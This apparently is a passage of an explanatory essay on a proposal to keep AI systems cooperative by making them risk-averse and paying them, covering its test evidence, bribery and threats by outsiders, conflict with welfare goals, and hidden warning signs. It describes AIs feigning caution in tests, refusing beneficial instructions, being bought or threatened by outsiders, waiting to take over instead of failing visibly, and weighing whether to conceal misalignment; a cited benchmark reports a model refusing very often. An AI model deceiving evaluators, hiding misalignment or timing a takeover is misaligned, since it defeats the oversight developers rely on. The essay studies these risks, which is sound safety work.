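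The experiments show that small models extend a learned pattern to larger numbers, but a capable model feigning caution would do the same in any test it recognised. Passing a test with hypothetical stakes is therefore weak evidence that a model's caution is real, though failing one can show that the caution hasn't generalised.

### Could it reason its way out?

An AI with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) can prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. This preference seems foolish, so a sophisticated AI might abandon CARA on reflection. Thornley and MacAskill answer that CARA is internally consistent. An agent that follows it maximises expected utility, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

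It also keeps the agent cautious when a good bet is repeated many times, which makes an overall loss unlikely and would overcome many other kinds of caution. Suppose a bet offers an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. At α = 0.01, one such bet is worth about −$39 to the agent, so the agent refuses it. A hundred independent bets are worth a hundred times that, about −$3,900, so the agent refuses the whole set too, even though the set gains $2,500 on average and loses money less than 2% of the time.

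Consistency removes one motive for change, but risk-neutrality is equally consistent, and recent models lean towards it. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between various sure amounts of game tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They class GPT-5.6 as risk-neutral and suggest that newer models more often calculate the expected value. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused very often, so greater capability doesn't always bring risk-neutrality. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

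### Could someone else buy or threaten it?

If developers can win an AI's cooperation for $394, an outsider might outbid them. Thornley and MacAskill reply that an offer's credibility matters more to a risk-averse AI than its size. If the AI thinks the outsider is at most 50% likely to pay, it will prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developers, even if the outsider offers the whole universe.

By the same arithmetic, an outsider can win over an AI that trusts its developers less. If the AI thinks the outsider is 60% likely to pay, an offer of about $180 is enough. Threats may be even more dangerous. At α = 0.01, for an AI with no other wealth, a one-in-100-million chance of losing $2,000 lowers expected utility by almost five, while no prize can raise it by more than one. An adversary who could make even a tiny risk of such a loss credible would have great leverage over the AI.

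### Does it fit an AI's other goals?

An AI that is risk-averse about money will also be risk-averse about human welfare if it cares about welfare and can turn money into welfare at a fixed rate. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people greatly if following it would slightly raise the risk of a terrible future. In the extreme, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate.

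Thornley and MacAskill reply that payment would often keep the AI obedient, because it could use the money to make a catastrophe less bad. An AI that is 90% sure of getting and spending its pay in a catastrophe would tolerate instructions that made a catastrophe about ten times more likely. It would need to be more than 99.9% sure to tolerate a thousandfold increase, which is possible when the initial risk is tiny. They concede that this leaves part of the problem unsolved, and advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without other constraints. They think CARA fits better with an AI whose main aim is to follow instructions within fixed rules.

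### Would it hide the warning signs?

A risk-neutral AI with a 5% chance of taking over might try, and it would fail 19 times out of 20, which would alert everyone. A risk-averse AI would instead accept payment for its work and wait. If its chance of taking over later exceeded its confidence that it would be paid, its first attempt might succeed, and developers would have missed the warnings that earlier failed attempts would have given them.

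The proposal is to pay AIs to reveal their misalignment, as a substitute for those warnings. Developers could then study these AIs and test their safety methods on them. But the payment has to be worth more to an AI than its future prospects as well as its present ones. Suppose an AI is 51% sure it would be paid but expects a 90% chance of taking over next year. If its utility is capped at 1, revealing its misalignment is worth at most 0.51, while staying silent is worth about 0.9.
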